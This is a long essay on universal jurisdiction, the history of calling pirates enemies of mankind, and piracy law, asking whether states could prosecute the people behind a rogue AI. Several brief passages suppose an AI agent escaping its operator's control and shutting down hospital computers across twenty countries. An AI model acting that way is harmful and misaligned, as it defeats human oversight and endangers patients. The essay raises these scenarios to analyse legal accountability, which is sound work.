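# Universal jurisdiction and the enemy of all mankind, from piracy to rogue AI

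## When a state may try a crime committed abroad

Universal jurisdiction is the power of a state to try a crime committed abroad, by foreigners against foreigners, that did the state no special harm. International law allows such trials for only a few crimes. Piracy was the first, and lawyers called the pirate *hostis humani generis*, Latin for "enemy of the human race". In the twentieth century, treaties and courts added war crimes, torture and genocide, and judges began to apply the label to torturers as well.

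To try a foreigner for any other crime committed abroad, a state must show a link, or nexus, between itself and the crime. Most of the law on the subject concerns which links count and what a state may do once it has one.

### Making law, holding trials and making arrests

*Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga 2020), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, splits jurisdiction into three powers. A state prescribes when it makes conduct a crime, adjudicates when its courts try the case, and enforces when it makes people comply, for instance by arresting a suspect or seizing a ship. A state holds all three powers at home and seldom needs to tell them apart there. The distinction matters abroad, because a parliament can outlaw conduct in another country without sending anyone there, while a police officer who makes an arrest on a foreign street is doing the local police's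 job.

The leading judgment is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. A French ship and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey had put a Frenchman on trial over the collision. France objected, but the court found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The judges were strict about enforcement, holding that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. They gave states much more freedom in prescribing and adjudicating, writing that international law leaves them "a wide measure of discretion" except where a specific rule forbids something.

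Read literally, that second passage would let any state criminalise anything done by anyone anywhere, unless an objector could show a rule against it. Kamminga thinks the practice of states does not support this reading, and that a state needs a "sufficient connection" to the event. Kontorovich, an American law professor and a critic of broad universal jurisdiction, sets a stricter requirement in *The Piracy Analogy*. He says the link must be clear enough to give the state priority over other states with a claim, because conduct abroad nearly always happens on another state's territory and two states can therefore claim the same case. He adds that these disputes have damaged relations between governments and could, at worst, lead to fighting.

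The choice between these readings matters for any new crime. On the literal reading, a state that wants to punish foreigners for conduct abroad needs no special doctrine, and its critics must show that international law prohibits it. On the other reading, the state must justify its jurisdiction. The second reading seems closer to how governments behave, since they usually name a link between themselves and the crime.

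The case of Nicolás Maduro shows how a state can be entitled to try a person it had no right to seize abroad. US forces seized Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and his wife, Cilia Flores, at their home in Caracas in January 2026 and took them to New York. Prosecutors there had charged Maduro years earlier with conspiring to send cocaine into the United States. On 8 October 2026 they unsealed a new indictment that added torture, according to the Associated Press article *Nicolás Maduro was already facing life in prison* (2026). The US ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, had described the raid as "a law enforcement operation in furtherance of lawful indictments".

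Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro's Capture Was Not a Legal "Law Enforcement Operation"* (2026) accepts that the indictment may be lawful but argues that this does not make the raid lawful. US criminal law can apply to conduct in Venezuela, but US police may not act in another state without its consent. On the same analysis, an American court may try Maduro now that he is in New York, whether or not his capture was legal.

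Most international lawyers seem to share this view of the capture. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026), written by the head of its international law programme, found no justification for it in international law. Heritage Foundation's *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?* defends the operation's legality but concedes that scholars overwhelmingly assume it violated Venezuela's sovereignty. Its defence rests partly on the argument that a government can consent to foreign intervention, and that the United States recognises Edmundo González, whom it regards as the winner of the 2024 election, as the head of Venezuela's government. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't change the rule, because the dispute is about who can consent for Venezuela.

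US courts can try a defendant even if the arrest was illegal, under the Ker–Frisbie doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* recounts that the Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1992 to a man whom kidnappers had taken from Mexico at the US government's behest. Kamminga reports that most other states have turned against the idea. The Lowy Institute notes that in Australia an unlawful capture would probably cause the prosecution to fail.

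Maduro's lawyers also claim immunity, which shields certain officials from the courts of other states. Montero, in *Jueza del caso Maduro autoriza reservar documentos de la defensa*, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the hearing on that claim. A state can have to let a suspect go because of the office the suspect holds, even if it has a valid link to the crime.

In 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina, the UN Security Council treated his arrest and trial as separate matters. In resolution 138, it asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation" to Argentina but also noted the worldwide concern that Eichmann should face justice. It did not ask Israel to send him back, and Israel went on to try him.

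### The ordinary links

Territory is the oldest and least disputed link between a state and a crime. A state may try a theft committed in its capital, whatever the thief's nationality. It may also try crimes aboard ships on its register, which are treated much like its own soil. When someone fires across a border and kills a person on the other side, the state where the victim falls may try the killer, because part of the crime took place there. Prosecutors interpret this principle broadly. Transnational Litigation Blog describes American wire fraud cases in which the fraudsters and victims were all abroad, and the link was that the dollars had passed through US bank accounts.

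In other cases, only the consequences occur on the state's territory, as when foreign companies agree abroad to fix prices and so raise them for buyers there. Lawyers disagree about which basis for jurisdiction covers these cases. Transnational Litigation Blog lists harm inside the country as one of the links on which US criminal law relies. Kamminga treats the "effects principle" as mainly a matter of civil and commercial law, and says states have not settled what it contains. Kontorovich puts the price-fixing conspiracy under the protection of state interests. The classification matters less than the underlying doubt about the state's claim to try the person who acted, which weakens the further the consequence lies from the act.

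A second link is the offender's nationality. A state may prosecute its own citizen for sexually abusing children on a trip abroad, and several states do. The link also covers companies, so a state may regulate what a firm incorporated there does in other countries.

The victim's nationality is a more contested basis for jurisdiction. A state that relies on it tries a foreigner for hurting one of its citizens abroad, and the foreigner may have had no reason to think about that state's law. Three judges of the International Court of Justice wrote in 2002, in a case between Congo and Belgium, that this basis now meets "relatively little opposition", at least for some offences. Kamminga connects the change to treaties on torture and terrorist bombing that include this basis. The Maduro indictment is an example, because its torture charges concern American as well as Venezuelan victims, according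 to Associated Press' *New U.S. indictment charges Maduro with overseeing machine of repression* (2026).

The last basis for jurisdiction is the protective principle, which covers acts abroad that threaten a state's vital interests. The standard example is a foreigner who prints counterfeits of the state's banknotes in another country. No one doubts that the principle exists, but its conditions are loose. Kontorovich (2019), in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, warns that if harm and causation are read broadly, the principle could cover so much conduct abroad that it would come close to universal jurisdiction.

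These links overlap, and several states can each have one to the same crime. Kamminga calls it "far too simplistic" to suppose that a case is automatically lawful because it fits one of the principles, and observes that governments choose among the principles to suit their policies. The United States favors the effects principle, which serves its commercial interests, and strongly criticizes universal jurisdiction, which could bring its officials and soldiers before foreign courts.

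### Universal jurisdiction as the exception

The torture of Venezuelans by Venezuelan officials in Venezuela does not, by itself, have any of the ordinary links to the United States. A court that tries such a crime needs another basis, most obviously universal jurisdiction, which applies wherever the crime took place and whatever the nationality of the offender and the victim. In Kontorovich's account, all the other bases follow from a state's authority over its own land and people, while universal jurisdiction can override the authority of other states. Any state may prosecute, even if the home states of the accused and the victims object, but none is required to.

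The crime itself takes the place of a link to the state. In theory, the state acts for the international community rather than for itself, so it cannot decide alone which crimes qualify. Under Kamminga's test, a crime qualifies only if it has been made subject to universal jurisdiction by a multilateral treaty or by customary international law (the rules that arise from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it). Kamminga gives genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture as examples. If a parliament declares a new offence universal, it has made a law for its own courts, and other governments are free to reject the claim.

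Universal jurisdiction also does not let police make arrests in other countries. It widens a state's power to make laws and try cases, but the *Lotus* rule on arrests still applies. A suspect who stays at home is therefore safe from arrest if the government there will not hand anyone over, even though every court in the world may be entitled to hear the case. In the modern cases that Kamminga describes, the accused was in the prosecuting state and had no other tie to it. Pirates are a special case because a warship can board their ship on the high seas without entering any state's territory.

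Governments accept the principle of universal jurisdiction but disagree about nearly everything else about it. The UN General Assembly put the subject on its agenda at its 64th session, in 2009, at the request of Tanzania, acting for the African states. It was still on the agenda for the 81st session, in 2026. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* summary, the Assembly confirmed at its 80th session that a working group would take up the subject at the 81st, and invited the group to consider how universal jurisdiction "is distinct from other related concepts". Some delegates want to keep it as a last resort. Senegal's representative, quoted in the United Nations' *Concluding Consideration of Universal Jurisdiction*, wanted states to use it only when another state is unable or unwilling to exercise its own jurisdiction.

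### Two neighbours: extradite or prosecute, and the International Criminal Court

Many treaties on serious crimes impose a duty to extradite or prosecute, which requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to put the case to its own prosecutors or hand the suspect to a state that will. Unlike universal jurisdiction, which a state may choose not to use, this duty is binding. In a case that Belgium brought, the International Court of Justice found in 2012 that Senegal had breached the UN convention against torture by failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who was living in Senegal.

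The power to try a crime committed abroad and the duty to prosecute it are sometimes confused, partly because they often occur together. A state cannot refer a foreigner to its prosecutors for a crime committed abroad unless its courts have the power to hear the case, so a treaty that imposes the duty usually requires its members to create the power. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 go further and oblige states to search for people suspected of certain violations of the laws of war, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross statement *UN General Assembly 80th session*.

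Scholars disagree about whether a treaty of this kind creates universal jurisdiction in the full sense. Kontorovich holds that states which allow one another to try certain offenders have only delegated their ordinary jurisdiction. This depends on consent, so a state that never signed has delegated nothing. Kamminga reads some modern treaties more broadly. Their clauses on the victim's nationality can apply to nationals of states that never joined, and Kamminga infers that the clauses reflect a rule of customary law, which would bind all states. Crimes involving AI are too new for any such custom to exist, so Kontorovich's reading is the safer basis for planning.

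Universal jurisdiction belongs to national courts, not to the International Criminal Court in The Hague, an international body that tries individuals for the core crimes of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, the court can usually act only if the state where the crime took place or the state of the accused's nationality has joined the treaty or accepted the court's authority for the occasion. (The conditions for aggression are tighter.) The UN Security Council can also refer a situation in a state that never joined, as it did with Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005. Without that consent or a referral, the court cannot try a case, even where a national court with universal jurisdiction might.

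### Rogue AI and the people behind it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts harmfully on its own, outside the control of anyone responsible for it. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a narrower term, "potentially rogue AI", for an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio wants to prevent disasters, so he defines the term by what a system might do. Criminal courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and that harm can be far less than catastrophic.

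Because software can't be imprisoned, a prosecutor would have to look to the people and companies around it, who fall into three roles. The operator is the person or company that starts or directs the system. The host is the person or company whose computers it runs on, perhaps without their knowledge. An enabler is anyone else whose help the system depends on, such as a supplier of money, accounts, chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One company can be both operator and host.

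Bengio describes two ways a rogue AI might arise. Somebody might build it to do harm, or might give it an acceptable goal that it then pursues by harmful means. Most serious crimes have a mental element, meaning the prosecution must prove what the accused knew or intended. An operator who gave the system an acceptable goal may not have intended any harm.

Suppose an operator in one country starts an AI agent on rented servers in another and loses control of it, and the agent then shuts down hospital computers in twenty more. The ordinary grounds for jurisdiction already give many states a claim. Each of the twenty can cite harm on its territory and to its citizens. The operator's country can claim jurisdiction because the operator is its national and first acted there, and the country with the servers can do so because the agent ran there. It is a separate question whether any of these states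 has a criminal law that fits. But the operator may by then be living in a country that the agent never affected and that has no treaty duty to extradite or prosecute. Courts there could act only if the crime itself gave them jurisdiction. If a rogue AI harms people in many countries, may any country try its operator, its host or its enablers?

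## How pirates came to be called enemies of all mankind, and what the label permits

Histories of the phrase usually begin with the Roman statesman Cicero, who was writing about promises rather than jurisdiction. In *On Duties*, he argued that a Roman must keep faith even with an enemy in war. His model was Regulus, a general who returned to Carthage after being released on parole, and died there under torture, because he had given his word. Cicero made an exception for pirates. In his view, a captive who swears to pay pirates a ransom and then doesn't pay commits no perjury, because a pirate is not a lawful enemy but *communis hostis omnium*, the common enemy of all.

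In *The Enemy of All Humanity*, a philosopher's history and defence of the phrase, Luban (2018) finds two separate claims in Cicero, that everybody is at war with the pirate and that nobody has to keep a promise to one. War alone can't explain the second claim, since Regulus had to keep his word to the Carthaginians while Rome was at war with them. The rule also seems unwise, because pirates who know that ransom promises are worthless have little reason to bargain or to spare their captives. Cicero did not argue for either claim, so later writers had to supply the reasons.

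Scholars disagree about how much Cicero meant. Daniel Heller-Roazen, in the book *The Enemy of All*, reads the passage as expelling the pirate from all law and from the fellowship of human beings. Krever (2018), in *The ideological origins of piracy in international legal thought*, objects that such readings project modern ideas back onto Rome. Cicero's community of nations was in practice Rome and its allies, and he did not say that every nation should hunt pirates down, let alone that its courts had power over them. Roman policy also suggests a narrower reading. The pirates of the time were mostly Cilicians, from the southern coast of what is now Turkey, who sailed in large fleets and seem to have fought for a king at war with Rome. Rome sent Pompey against them in 67 BC, and he defeated them, accepted their surrender and gave them land and towns. Cicero supported Pompey but criticised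 the deal, which was the sort of bargain he thought could not be binding.

Cicero also used the phrase against a Roman official. In 70 BC he prosecuted Verres, a former governor of Sicily, who went into exile after the first hearing. Cicero then published the speeches he had not needed to deliver, and in one of them accused Verres of keeping captured pirates in his own house instead of having them executed. He called the pirate the common enemy of all nations and peoples, and called Verres a pirate too. In *Enemy of All Humanity*, a reply to Luban, de Wilde (2018) argues that Cicero was really aiming the phrase at Verres, for sheltering pirates. Cicero later called Mark Antony an enemy of all, and de Wilde concludes that Romans were already using the language for pirates to put political opponents beyond the law's protection. Verres is a weak precedent for applying the label to those who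 host or enable a rogue AI, because he stood trial for abusing his office and enriching himself, and Cicero called him a pirate only as an insult.

### From the devil to the law of nations

Writers used the phrase "enemy of the human race" for others before lawyers made it a term for pirates. Pliny the Elder used it for the emperor Nero, and Pope Gregory the Great, who died in 604, used it for the devil. It later entered the Church's rite of exorcism.

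Luban credits Bartolus of Sassoferrato, a fourteenth-century Italian jurist, with turning Cicero's phrase into *hostis generis humani*. This attribution is open to doubt because de Wilde quotes the same commentary by Bartolus as equating pirates with enemies "of faith and of the Prince". It is clearer that a pirate's legal status let anyone take his property with impunity.

If Bartolus did reword Cicero, the new wording changed the idea from a common enemy, with whom each people has its own quarrel, to an enemy of humanity, who has wronged the human species as a single injured party. Luban allows that Bartolus may have meant no more than Cicero did. Krever dates the idea of a universal enemy later, to the sixteenth century, and traces it to religion. Habsburg Spain faced Ottoman raiders in the Mediterranean and Protestant ones in the Atlantic, and both looked like threats to Christendom itself.

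For sixteenth-century jurists, the main consequence of the label was a right to kill. The Italian jurist Pierino Belli wrote in 1563 that hostilities require a public declaration of war, except against pirates, who are already at war. Even a private person could attack and kill them. De Wilde points out that Belli was mainly granting immunity to the killers, though some readers see an early form of universal jurisdiction in his rule. In 1582 Balthazar de Ayala, a Spanish jurist writing during the Dutch revolt, classed rebels with pirates and robbers, and thought that they deserved harsher treatment than a regular enemy. Philip II of Spain had already proscribed the leader of the revolt, William of Orange, as an enemy of humanity in 1580, and an assassin shot William dead four years later.

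Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught at Oxford, argued that pirates, like robbers and rebels, lost the protection of the laws of war because they had broken the law of nations, which he pictured as a treaty among all mankind. They lacked a public cause, which only a sovereign could supply. A sovereign's licence to rob enemy shipping in wartime could therefore turn a pirate into a privateer.

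Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, rejected much of this in 1625. He judged a group by why it had formed. The members of a state unite to enjoy rights, even if they sometimes commit crimes, while pirates unite to do wrong. Pirates could therefore become a lawful community without anyone's licence if they took up another way of life. Grotius also rejected Cicero's rule on promises, arguing that a promise to pirates binds because they are human beings and share in the law of nature. A British judicial opinion of 1934 cites him for the view that pirates lose their nationality, but Luban notes that he never held it. Grotius thus held both that any state may punish pirates and that pirates still have rights, positions that later writers often treat as incompatible.

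In Krever's account, Grotius also made the pirate a secular figure, the enemy of everyone's right to trade. Samuel von Pufendorf, one of Grotius's successors, instead made a religious argument in 1672. Defending Cicero, he argued that pirates destroy the social bond that God instituted and so can't appeal to it. He added that their way of life was an open profession of atheism and that they should get no benefit from an oath. In the next century, Christian Wolff wrote that all nations have the right to punish those who make war for its own sake, whom he called monsters.

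The English jurist Edward Coke called the pirate *hostis humani generis* in a 1628 treatise on criminal law, and Luban takes his wording to suggest that the phrase was already stock legal language. William Blackstone explained the phrase in his *Commentaries* (1769). He argued that the pirate has renounced the benefits of society and gone back to the state of nature, and that the pirate's declaration of war on all mankind obliges all mankind to declare war in return. Blackstone concluded from this state of war that every community may punish the pirate in self-defence.

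In 1758 the Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel extended the label to professional poisoners, murderers and arsonists. He held that any state that seized them could execute them, wherever they had committed their crimes. Luban thinks Vattel was less concerned with the harm they did than with their stealth. Nobody can guard against a professional poisoner, who needs no grudge against the victim, so all public security suffers. Vattel also applied the label to nations that ravage for pleasure, citing Attila, Genghis Khan and Tamerlane, and said other nations could unite to punish or even exterminate such peoples. This condemns a whole people for what its armies do, and Luban calls it an invitation to genocide.

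### What made a pirate worse than a highwayman

Robbers on land also steal, kidnap and kill, so Luban asks why lawyers hated pirates more than highwaymen. He finds most of the usual answers inadequate.

Luban disputes several explanations for why pirates were singled out as enemies of all mankind. Plenty of crimes on land trap their victims, and ancient pirates raided coastal towns and often held their hostages ashore, so the special terror of being attacked far from land, with no way to escape, doesn't explain the label. Pirates also hadn't cut themselves off from all human society, since they had comrades and friendly home ports, and whole communities lived by piracy. Their cruelty and the damage they did to commerce didn't set them apart either, Luban argues, because brigands were just as bad wherever governments were weak.

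The explanation in most law books is that the high seas belong to no state. A highwayman is always on some state's territory, and that state has the first claim to try him. No state has that claim over a pirate on the high seas, so any state may act. Luban accepts this as a reason for universal jurisdiction, but it doesn't explain why a pirate deserves less good faith than a highwayman, or why anyone should think the pirate more wicked.

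Luban's own answer is that a pirate, unlike a highwayman, defies every state. By preying on all nations' ships and coasts, the pirate shows contempt for state authority itself. Luban calls this generalised lèse-majesté, after the old crime of insulting a sovereign. The theory explains why a licence made so much difference. A privateer might do everything a pirate did, but he did it in a state's service and so did not insult state authority.

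De Wilde replies that Luban's explanation doesn't fit Cicero. The pirates of the Mediterranean were surrounded by Roman provinces, not by a system of states, and the Romans had no abstract idea of the state as separate from its people. In Cicero's speech against Verres, the pirate is the enemy of nations and peoples. Roman legal texts also put pirates and bandits in the same class, which leaves little of the contrast that Luban wants to explain.

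Luban's theory seems weak as a reading of Cicero, and Luban himself leaves open whether Cicero had anything like it in mind. It fits Gentili better, because Gentili thought only a sovereign's permission separated a combatant from a criminal. But the theory can't cover everyone who used the phrase, since Wolff called brigands enemies of the human race and Vattel applied the label to poisoners, who worked on land.

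The theory also limits the comparison with pirates. A company that carelessly loses control of an AI system may do enormous harm in many countries without defying the authority of any of them. An operator who keeps moving a dangerous system from country to country so that no government can shut it down would be much closer to Luban's pirate.

### The tyrant as an alternative ancestor

Pirates rob for their own gain, but most of the people lawyers now call enemies of humanity, such as torturers and organisers of genocide, have worked for governments. Luban therefore calls the comparison with pirates a linguistic false friend and proposes the tyrant as a better precedent.

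He finds this figure in *On Duties* as well. Cicero asks whether it is ever right to wrong another person for one's own advantage, and answers no. He then tests that answer on Phalaris, a Sicilian ruler famous for cruelty. Cicero argues that we have no fellowship with a tyrant and that it is morally right to kill one, just as a surgeon cuts off a diseased limb to save the body. Later he says that "our tyrant", meaning Julius Caesar, deserved his death. Caesar had wanted to be king of the Roman people and master of the world, Cicero writes, and whoever killed such a man could expect lasting gratitude and glory.

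Unlike a pirate, who lives outside the law, a tyrant claims to stand above it. Luban traces this idea from Plato and Aristotle to John Locke. Locke called a ruler a declared enemy of mankind if he denied his subjects recourse to the law. Aristotle observed that tyrants protect themselves by banning clubs and common meals and by setting friends and classes against one another. Luban sees this as an attack on the basic human need to live together in a political community. Genocide goes further by trapping victims in their own country.

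Luban himself raises an obvious difficulty. Ancient writers hated tyrants for what they did to keep power, not for mass murder of their own peoples, and the Nazi death camps did nothing to secure Hitler's rule. Luban answers that tyranny comes first, since Hitler and Stalin had to become tyrants before they could murder on such a scale. But that makes tyranny a precondition of these crimes, which is a weaker connection than being their ancestor.

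De Wilde suspects that the case for tracing the label to tyrants instead of pirates is philosophical rather than historical. Writers did call tyrants enemies of humanity, but rulers and revolutionaries used the same words against their opponents, with far deadlier results. Tracing the label to tyrants doesn't make it any gentler either. Cicero thought promises to pirates weren't binding, but he wanted tyrants killed and did not suggest trying them first.

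The case of the tyrant provides a different argument for universal jurisdiction. Foreign courts may try a pirate because the crime happened outside every state's territory, whereas on Luban's account they may try a tyrant because he runs the state and its own courts can't try him. Most people behind a rogue AI would not have that protection, since an ordinary company is subject to the courts of the country where it operates. The argument would apply to them only if their own government were using the system or shielding them.

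### An enemy to fight or a criminal to try

Luban thinks the phrase "enemy of all humanity" is ambiguous in three ways. It can state a rule about courts or a judgment about evil. It can describe someone to fight or someone to put on trial. And nobody has settled what "humanity" means.

Lawyers who extended the label to slave traders, Adolf Eichmann and torturers wanted a legal result, usually jurisdiction over a crime committed elsewhere, and they justified it by the wickedness of the crime. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on Eichmann's trial, called him an enemy of the human race as a moral judgment, but rejected the comparison with pirates as a ground for trying him. Luban wants to keep both the moral judgment and the legal result, because he thinks states create a community of humanity partly by holding such people to account.

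The choice between fighting pirates as enemies and trying them as criminals matters most in practice. An army may kill an enemy soldier without a hearing, but must respect the laws of war. A criminal suspect has a right to a trial. An outlaw, in the old sense of the word, has neither protection. For centuries, writers on piracy moved among these three categories, sometimes within a few lines. Standard Ebooks' *An Abstract of the Civil Law and Statute Law Now in Force* reproduces a legal summary from Captain Charles Johnson's eighteenth-century history of the pirates. The summary first calls the pirate a common enemy with whom nobody need keep an oath, but then says that only people with a government, a treasury and some means of making peace deserve the honour of being called enemies. By this test, Algiers and Tunis, which had grown from pirate bases into states, had earned the formalities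 of war.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects to Luban's whole project. In Duff's theory, a criminal trial calls a member of a community to answer for breaking norms that its members share. To call people enemies of all humanity is to say that they belong to no community, which leaves them nobody to answer to. One could fight them or lock them up, but a trial would make no sense. On this view, Arendt contradicted herself when she called Eichmann both a new type of criminal and an enemy of the human race.

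Luban rejects the premise, arguing that an enemy of humanity is still a human being and that the purpose of the trial is to affirm this. He allows force if nothing else will stop the crimes, but once the suspect is captured, only a fair trial may follow. Grotius reasoned similarly about promises to pirates, so Luban's position has older roots than he claims.

For rogue AI, the two meanings apply to different things. Switching off a dangerous system or wiping the servers it runs on counts as stopping it, and the software has no right to a hearing. Its operator, host and enablers keep all the rights of the accused. A government that called the system and everyone involved with it an enemy of mankind would blur this distinction, and might treat a negligent hosting company as a military target.

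Defining "humanity" is the hardest of the three problems. Luban argues that it can't just mean everyone alive, because a mere set of people has no moral or legal standing. It could also mean a quality, as when Arendt described genocide as a crime against "the human status", meaning the fact that the world contains many peoples. Luban settles on a moral community of all human beings, though he agrees with Duff that this community is only embryonic. It has no government, so it must act through national courts and international bodies, and a sceptic will say that each of these decides for itself what humanity wants.

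### Outlaws, special courts and the war on terror

The best-known version of that sceptical complaint is in the German jurist Carl Schmitt's *The Concept of the Political* (1932). Schmitt argued that particular states, not humanity, fight wars, and that some of them claim to fight in humanity's name. In his view, a state that does this denies that its enemy is human and can then carry the war to any extreme. One of his examples was Francis Bacon, who had applied the label to the native peoples of the Americas to justify conquering them.

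Schmitt's record damages his credibility. In 1934 he defended Hitler's summary killing of opponents as the highest form of justice, and Luban points out that he later described the Jews as enemies in much the way he had condemned. His record doesn't refute his argument, but the Nazi period does complicate it. The Nazis killed in the name of the German people, as de Wilde notes, and did not need the word "humanity" to dehumanise their victims.

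The French Revolution is stronger evidence. Robespierre, the Jacobin leader, called Louis XVI's supporters enemies of humanity and wanted the king executed without a trial, but the king got a trial of sorts before the revolutionary assembly. In March 1793 the Jacobins decreed that counter-revolutionaries were *hors-la-loi*, outside the law, and could be executed without trial. By the following year they spoke mostly of enemies of the people. A law of June 1794 denied such defendants a lawyer, let the court do without witnesses and allowed jurors to convict on "moral evidence" when there was no material proof. De Wilde, drawing on the historian Dan Edelstein, takes the king's case as the template for what followed. The Jacobins extended an exception they had made for one extraordinary defendant to anyone they suspected of subversion.

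De Wilde argues that the concept tends to produce parallel systems of justice, in which ordinary criminals keep their rights while enemies of humanity lose both the rights of a suspect and those of a lawful combatant. His most recent example is the treatment of suspected terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush called the militants "enemies of humanity" in a 2005 speech. His administration classed captives as unlawful combatants, argued that the Geneva Conventions did not protect them, and planned to try them before military commissions. John Yoo, a government lawyer who had helped build the legal case, defended it by comparing the captives to pirates and slave traders, people "so bad that they were not given protection of the laws". He said there had been no specific provisions for trying pirates.

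Yoo was wrong about the history, since Coke discussed pirates in a book on crimes and the summary in Johnson's book set out the piracy statutes then in force. But anyone who knew the label better than the law could easily have made the same mistake. Krever collects similar statements from the same years. One commentator said that sailors who saw a pirate sank the ship rather than making an arrest. The law professor Louis René Beres argued that all nations may exterminate terrorists as they once could pirates.

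Krever's collection also includes an example that supports Luban's argument. Two months after the attacks, the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter wrote in the *New York Times* that members of al-Qaeda were "international outlaws, like pirates". Her article, whose headline called for their trial before the world, used the comparison to support prosecution, while Yoo used it to support indefinite detention.

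Luban concedes that the label can be terribly abused. He wants to strip it of its animal and demonic imagery and confine it to people who will get a fair trial and humane punishment. He says that in nearly six hundred years only the most radical Jacobins thought it ruled out prosecution, and that modern lawyers have used it to bring people to court. He also recalls the mark of Cain, which Eichmann's prosecutor mentioned alongside the Latin phrase. In the Bible, God banishes Cain for murder but marks him so that nobody will kill him. Luban reads the mark as the protection that law gives even to the worst offender.

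The claim about six hundred years is too generous. Belli let private persons kill pirates on sight, and Philip II applied the label to a political opponent he wanted dead. Both uses left room for a trial but didn't require one. De Wilde shows that governments used these words when they set up special courts and prisons, but not that the words led them to do so. The Jacobins were fighting a civil war, and the Bush administration wanted to hold and question its prisoners and had other legal arguments for doing so. The evidence suggests that the label makes such measures easier to defend, and that Luban's condition is effective only to the extent that courts can enforce it. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that the detainees at Guantánamo Bay could not be denied the right to challenge their detention, but 41 men were still there ten years later.

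Luban's remaining argument is that no other phrase expresses both that these crimes are radically evil and that they are everyone's business. International judges seem to have managed without it. The Nuremberg tribunal never used it, and Luban found it only twice in the decisions of later international courts, once in a quotation from an American judgment. He explains that those courts did not depend on universal jurisdiction, so they did not need the comparison with pirates. De Wilde suspects that they also knew where the phrase had led. Neither scholar offers evidence of the judges' reasons. The judges still convicted people of genocide and crimes against humanity under written definitions of those crimes. A legislature that wanted the people behind a rogue AI prosecuted could likewise define the crime in writing.

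## The law of piracy: which acts count, who may seize and who may try

For most of its history, piracy had no agreed written definition. In 1819 the US Congress made it a crime to commit piracy "as defined by the law of nations" and left the courts to find the definition. Thomas Smith, a sailor charged under the new law, had mutinied aboard a privateer, seized another armed ship and robbed a Spanish vessel. In *United States v. Smith* (1820), the Supreme Court upheld the law. The judges found that writers disagreed about the details but all counted robbery at sea as piracy, and held that this was definite enough for a trial. The court added that all nations may punish pirates, "whether natives or foreigners", and the D.C. Circuit relied on those words in *United States of America v. Ali Mohamed Ali* (2013).

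Piracy does not require a completed robbery. In 1931 armed men in two junks chased a Chinese cargo junk on the high seas and fired on it for over half an hour, until other ships intervened and the Royal Navy took the attackers to Hong Kong. A jury found them guilty, subject to a ruling on whether piracy requires an actual robbery. The colony's full court ruled that it does, and the men were acquitted. The government then put the question to the Privy Council in London, which held in *In re Piracy Jure Gentium* (1934) that a frustrated attempt at robbery is also piracy. The decision did not affect the acquittal.

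Neither case explains why any state may act. Judge John Bassett Moore gave the classic reason in his dissent in the *Lotus* case, where he raised piracy only as a contrast. Moore reasoned that no nation has the right or duty to police the high seas, so the pirate loses the protection of his flag and becomes an outlaw. He concluded that any nation may "in the interest of all capture and punish" the pirate (quoted in Shearer 2017, *Piracy*).

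The written definition of piracy comes from a draft convention that scholars at Harvard Law School published in 1932. The League of Nations had given up its own attempt to codify the subject because it doubted that piracy still mattered much. The Harvard draft counted killing, wounding and enslaving as piracy, as well as robbery. *Piracy* (Petrig, 2015) traces the draft's influence. In the 1950s the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, started from six articles that its rapporteur had simply translated into French from the Harvard text. Those articles shaped the High Seas Convention of 1958 and, through it, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, which contains the rule today.

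### What counts as piracy, and what doesn't

Article 101 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines piracy as "any illegal acts of violence or detention, or any act of depredation" (plunder), committed for private ends by the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft. The act must be directed against another ship or aircraft on the high seas, or against people or property in a place outside every state's jurisdiction. The definition also includes voluntarily helping to operate a ship, knowing the facts that make it a pirate ship, and inciting or intentionally facilitating any of these acts. Britain has enacted this wording as part of the law of nations. The United States never joined the convention, but its courts accept the definition as customary law.

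**Violence.** The Institute of International Law's *Piracy, Present Problems* (2023), a resolution by a private association of senior international lawyers, lists many qualifying acts, from killing and torture to holding a ship for ransom. It leaves out peaceful protest. It also includes attempts, which Article 101 doesn't mention. This adds less than it seems to, because firing at a ship is already an act of violence, whether or not the attackers get aboard. In April 2010, the five defendants in *United States v. Dire* attacked a US Navy frigate, the USS *Nicholas*, after mistaking it for a merchant ship. They stole nothing, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed their piracy convictions.

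Pirates caught before they attack are harder to prosecute. Article 103 helps, because a ship counts as a pirate ship as soon as the people in control of it intend to use it for piracy. Anyone who helps to run it and knows of the plan seems to commit piracy under Article 101(b), even if no victim comes into view. But the plan is hard to prove, since fishermen off Somalia also carried guns.

The **private ends** requirement excludes acts by states, and is what remains of the old difference between a pirate and a privateer. A navy that seizes a merchant ship unlawfully breaks other rules, but its sailors aren't pirates unless they have mutinied and taken control of their own ship, in which case Article 102 treats that ship as private. Lawyers disagree about whether political violence can be piracy. IAPH, the international association of ports, lists attacks with political ends among those the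 convention doesn't cover. But in 2013 a US appeals court held that anti-whaling activists who rammed Japanese ships and threw acid at them were acting for private ends, because no state had authorised them. That reading, which disregards motive, is more workable because almost any pirate could profess a cause. The International Law Commission has left the matter to its commentary, and Teillet (2023) criticised its first report on piracy for failing to clarify the private-ends and violence requirements.

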